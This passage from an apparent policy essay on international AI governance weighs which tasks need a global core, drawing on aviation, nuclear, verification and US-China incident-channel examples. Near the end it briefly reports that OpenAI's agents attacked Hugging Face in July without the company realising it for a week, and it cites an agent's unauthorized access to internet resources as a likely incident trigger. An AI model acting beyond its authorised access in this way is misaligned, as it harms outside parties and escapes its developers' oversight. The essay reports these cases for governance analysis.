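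Aviation offers a way to investigate across borders without a global investigator. Under an annex to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, the country where an accident happens leads the investigation, and the countries that designed, built and registered the aircraft can send representatives. Under that rule, Australia would have led the Medicare inquiry and the United States could have taken part. In practice, most of the evidence was on OpenAI's computers, and Australian investigators depended on the company to hand it over.

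## Which tasks need a common global core?

Under the aviation rule on accidents, states decide together who leads an inquiry, and national investigators carry it out. A hybrid design for AI would divide the work similarly, but its supporters still have to agree which tasks belong to the international body.

The usual guide is subsidiarity, the principle that a task moves to a higher level only when lower levels can't do it. Under the European Union's treaties, where the EU shares a power with its members, it may act only if they can't sufficiently achieve an aim themselves and if the EU could achieve it better because of the action's scale or effects. The second condition is easy to forget in debates about AI, but the failure of national regulators to control a dangerous model doesn't mean a global regulator would succeed.

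### Three questions for allocating a task

Subsidiarity doesn't specify when lower levels are unable to do a task. Three questions make it more precise:

1. Does the harm cross borders? If it doesn't, the people who suffer under a bad rule can press their own government to change it.
2. Does one failure defeat everyone's effort, as with a weakest-link good?
3. Is there time to correct mistakes? A legislature can repeal a bad rule on chatbots, but nobody can recall an open-weight model.

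The case for a common core is strongest when the harm crosses borders, a single failure is enough to cause it, and it can't be corrected in time. If the harm crosses borders but the other two conditions don't hold, governments can usually manage by sharing information and recognizing one another's work. An international body can make irreversible mistakes too, so the core's rules should be minimums that any state may exceed.

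| Task | Does harm cross borders? | Is one failure enough? | Is there time to correct mistakes? | Where the task belongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | Yes | Sometimes, if one state stays silent | Hours or days | Common channel and format |
| Capability thresholds | Yes | Yes, for the most dangerous capabilities | Little after release | Common minimum |
| Evaluation methods | Yes | Only if everyone uses the same method | Usually, between models | Several national institutes |
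| Verification of training limits | Yes | Yes | Little | Common, at least among the leading AI states |
| Product rules | Sometimes | No | Yes | National or regional |
| Liability | Sometimes | No | Yes | National, with treaties on enforcing judgments |
| AI in public services | Rarely | No | Usually | National or local |

Incident alerts are the easiest task to share because states give up little. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on April 26, 1986, the Soviet government announced nothing until workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted a convention that requires states to warn one another of accidents that could spread dangerous radiation abroad, and it took effect a month later.

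The global core should define capability thresholds and the format for reporting evaluation results, but leave the tests to institutes that design their own. A threshold defines which capability is too dangerous to release without safeguards, such as enabling a novice to make a biological weapon. If every country chooses its own threshold, a developer can publish its model from the most permissive country. An evaluation determines whether a particular model has crossed the threshold. If every country runs the same evaluation, a single flaw in it causes the same failure everywhere.

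A threshold in a treaty could be out of date before the treaty took effect. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, avoids this problem by letting its governing council adopt standards by a two-thirds vote. A standard then takes effect unless a majority of member states object. Thresholds for AI could change the same way, without new ratification each time.

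Verification is the hardest task technically. Yonadav Shavit (2023) describes one method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* AI chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training, developers would keep enough information to explain those records, and inspectors would examine a sample of chips. If a forbidden training run uses 1% of all registered chips and inspectors check 300 at random, the chance that they pick at least one of the chips involved is

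1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The calculation covers only registered chips. Grunewald and Fist's middle estimate was that smugglers brought 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. If all of them were as fast as Nvidia's H100, ran at 40% of their maximum speed and worked together, they could reach the American state laws' threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks. Scattered buyers could not easily combine their chips, but with smuggling on this scale, inspectors would have to track chips from the factory.

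Parties to an agreement need a common system of verification, but it doesn't have to be global. From 1988, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites under a bilateral treaty, without an international body as intermediary. Rivals that don't trust a third party may prefer this arrangement.

The tasks that stay local can still involve harm. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm during a campaign in which it wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud and drove many into debt. But the victims could turn to Dutch courts, journalists and members of parliament, and the scandal brought down the government in January 2021. A global regulator of welfare software would have been further from the people who knew what had gone wrong.

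### Four proposals

In the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick (2024) expect overlapping institutions rather than a single one. Some would build scientific understanding, while others would set standards, spread the benefits of AI or address security threats. The forecast is realistic, since several such bodies already exist, but a regime complex can leave an urgent task undone because each institution assumes another will handle it.

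Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues (2023) propose a more definite core in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. It would work as follows:

1. An international organization sets minimum standards for how states oversee civilian AI.
2. Each state writes the standards into its law and licenses its own developers.
3. The organization audits the state's oversight, not individual companies, and certifies the state if it passes.
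4. Certified states refuse imports whose supply chains use AI from uncertified states, and stop selling them specialized chips. The organization can make both restrictions a condition of certification.

The fourth step would punish holdouts without a world police force, much as port inspections and financial blacklists do. It would work best on developers that need customers in certified countries. Suppose compliance costs $1 billion a year. A developer that earns $40 billion a year, 30% of it in those countries, would lose $12 billion by staying out, so it would have a strong reason to want its government certified. If it earned only 2% there, it would lose $800 million, which is less than the cost of complying.

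Customs officers would also struggle with the import rule. They can inspect a robot, but they can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a chair. An open-weight model can enter a country without passing through customs. The export rule is more practical because so few companies make advanced chips.

The international network of national AI institutes is much weaker than the organization Trager proposes, but it already exists. Its ten founding members share methods, which suits the evaluation work listed in the table, though the network has no authority over states or developers.

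The newest proposal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), came from Finland and Norway on September 21, 2026. Its signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed."

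Twenty-two leaders, representing 20 countries and the European Commission, signed the call at its launch, and support later grew to more than 30 countries. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories, and the call is not binding and sets no technical thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The signatories have not settled where the institution would sit. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would prefer something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) within the UN, but does not want people to reject the idea just because of the UN's name. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, hopes the smaller G7 and G20 will take it up, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, which cites Politico.

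| Proposal | Members | Powers | Enforcement | Holdouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie regime complex | Different for each institution | Science, standards, benefit-sharing, security | None overall | May join some institutions and avoid others |
| Trager and colleagues | Certified states | Sets standards and audits states | Trade restrictions by members | Lose markets and chips |
| Network of AI institutes | Ten founding members, without China | Shares evaluation methods | None | No penalty |
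| Finnish-Norwegian call | Open to all UN members | Standards, verification, convening states | Not specified | Not addressed |

The Finnish-Norwegian call covers most of the tasks that pass the three-question test, but it gives the institution no way to act on its findings. If a model crossed a threshold, the institution could summon governments to a meeting, but the signatories don't say who could then stop the release. Under Trager and colleagues' proposal, each certified state must have that power over its own developers and loses its certificate if it doesn't use it.

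### How aviation divides the work

Fifty-two states signed the Chicago Convention in 1944, but they could not agree who would control routes and fares. Britain wanted an international authority to allocate them, while the United States wanted open competition. They left those matters mostly to deals between pairs of countries and gave the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) the job of setting technical standards, which everyone needed. Member states agree to recognize one another's aircraft certificates and pilot licenses if these meet ICAO's minimum standards. Without this rule, an airline might need separate approval for the same aircraft in every country it served.

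National regulators license airlines and inspect aircraft. Since 1999 ICAO has audited the regulators, under a program that covers all its members. ICAO can't ground a plane or fine a government, but it can publish a warning that a state's oversight has a serious safety problem, and other states can act on that warning.

In June 2015 ICAO issued such a warning about Thailand. Japan and South Korea had already blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and in December the United States barred them from adding American routes. Thailand created a new regulator and inspected its airlines again. ICAO withdrew the warning in October 2017, but the United States did not restore Thailand's top rating until April 2025. ICAO made the finding, while the penalties came from countries that Thai airlines wanted to fly to.

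States accepted the core because it gave their airlines access to foreign airports and left them in charge at home. The core did not need every major power at the start. The Soviet Union joined ICAO only in 1970, but its absence did little damage because Soviet airlines mostly flew within the communist bloc. A frontier AI developer outside an agreement would affect countries beyond its own bloc more than Soviet airlines did.

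When countries accept each other's certificates, they also accept the mistakes in them. Regulators around the world relied heavily on the American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, a jet whose flight-control software could force its nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two of the jets crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, the European Union a day later, and the United States the day after that. Relying on one certificate had exposed many countries to the same error, but they could still ground the plane before the American regulator did. A common global core for AI should preserve that right, so that a state can block a model that an international body has cleared.

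### How nuclear governance divides the work

In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own or manage the most dangerous nuclear activities worldwide, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. The IAEA, founded in 1957, has a much narrower job. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and let the agency's inspectors confirm that none of it goes into bombs.

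Reactor safety remains a national task. The agency publishes safety standards and organizes reviews, but national regulators license the reactors and can shut them down. This division roughly follows the three questions. A state that secretly builds a bomb threatens other countries and can undo its neighbors' restraint. A reactor accident can also spread radiation abroad, but one unsafe plant doesn't undo the precautions at others, and the country that runs it has strong reasons to keep it safe.

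Aviation offered every member roughly the same deal, but the nuclear treaty was unequal. States without nuclear weapons gave them up in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of eventual disarmament. The five recognized nuclear powers kept their weapons and did not have to accept the same inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union both pressed other states to join because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. France and China, also recognized nuclear powers, did not join until 1992.

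A treaty in which the leading AI states inspect everyone except themselves would not cover the developers most likely to build a dangerous model. But those states least need an inspector's help and have the most to hide. They may agree to limits only if they can inspect each other, an arrangement closer to missile inspections than to IAEA inspections.

### Three objections to a narrow core

Critics who worry about catastrophe may think standards, audits and alerts are far too little. The nuclear record partly supports them. Before 1991, the IAEA's inspectors in Iraq looked mainly at sites the government had declared, while Iraq pursued a secret weapons program at others. In 1997, after the Gulf War had exposed the program, the agency drew up an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, though each state decides whether to accept it.

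Speed is a further difficulty. The IAEA has traditionally aimed to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of nearly weapons-ready material within a month. A three-week training run could begin and end between two monthly inspections, and a thief could copy the finished model in hours. Verification would therefore have to be nearly continuous for the largest data centers, and it could do little about models already in circulation. A narrow core can handle catastrophic risk only if its few powers are strong, including the power to enter data centers. An institution that covered many more subjects but lacked that power would be less useful.

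People who distrust central power have the opposite worry, that a narrow body will expand. ICAO began with the safety of air travel, took on hijacking in the 1970s, and in 2016 adopted a scheme to offset airlines' carbon emissions. The EU's subsidiarity rule hasn't been a strong check on this kind of expansion. The European Commission must reconsider a proposal if national parliaments holding enough votes, normally a third, object to it. Parliaments reached that threshold only three times between 2012 and 2016, and the Commission kept two of the three proposals.

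Expansion can be useful, as when the IAEA's broader access fixed a gap, but it is dangerous when nobody agreed to it. Governments could list the body's tasks in its founding treaty, require states to consent separately to each new task, and let its emergency powers expire unless members renew them. These safeguards would also slow useful changes, which is a reason to give the body quick procedures for updating thresholds but not for taking on new subjects.

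The third objection is the most serious at present, because the states that matter most can block the core. Trager's trade restrictions could work well against a small country. But if the United States stayed out, the certified states would have to do without American AI and try to deny chips to the country whose companies design most of them. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes President Trump as saying in November that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The American government has nevertheless agreed to share one of the tasks in the table with China.

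### What the US-China channel has produced

Earlier talks between the United States and China had gone badly. When officials met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side treated American fears of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). But that November, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Both became more interested in an emergency channel in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic revealed what Claude Mythos Preview could do.

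On September 20 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York. He kept chip controls, the subject that had derailed the earlier talks, out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The two sides held their first AI dialogue as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, Presidents Trump and Xi approved the dialogue and a channel for incidents. The official statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) differ on whether to call the technology AI or "super intelligence", but they describe the same two commitments and another exchange in November.

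The United States and China left the practical terms for later. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, says the November talks were meant to cover how to grade risks, what counts as a serious loss of control, which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, and what should happen if a government failed to do so. In mid-November it was still unclear what an "incident" was or who would staff each end of the line, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

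The definition could determine whether the channel carries a useful warning. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, two specialists suggested different triggers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an agent's unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. An attack like the one on Hugging Face in July might not count under the first definition, but would clearly count under the second if the victim were Chinese.

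In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the two governments also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week, Bessent announced that they had agreed that AI should never take major military action on its own, Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports. This would go beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but VOA did not find it in any written statement from the talks. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China's foreign ministry spoke of keeping AI under human control but did not mention specific military limits.

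The next AI dialogue was due on November 27, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in Taiwan's United Daily News. By early December, neither government appeared to have published results from it or announced that the incident channel was working. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that military officials had met separately about crisis communications and unsafe encounters between their forces, but that work on a memorandum about preventing accidents was slow. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15, according to Sky News Arabia.

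Even a finished channel would depend on domestic institutions. Triolo points out that both governments first need systems that make large AI companies report serious incidents. If the July agents had attacked a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, Washington would have had little to pass on at first, because OpenAI did not realize that its agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended. China would have seen an unexplained intrusion from American computers.

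Crisis communication also depends on both sides being willing to talk. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two countries' defense ministers, but China declined.
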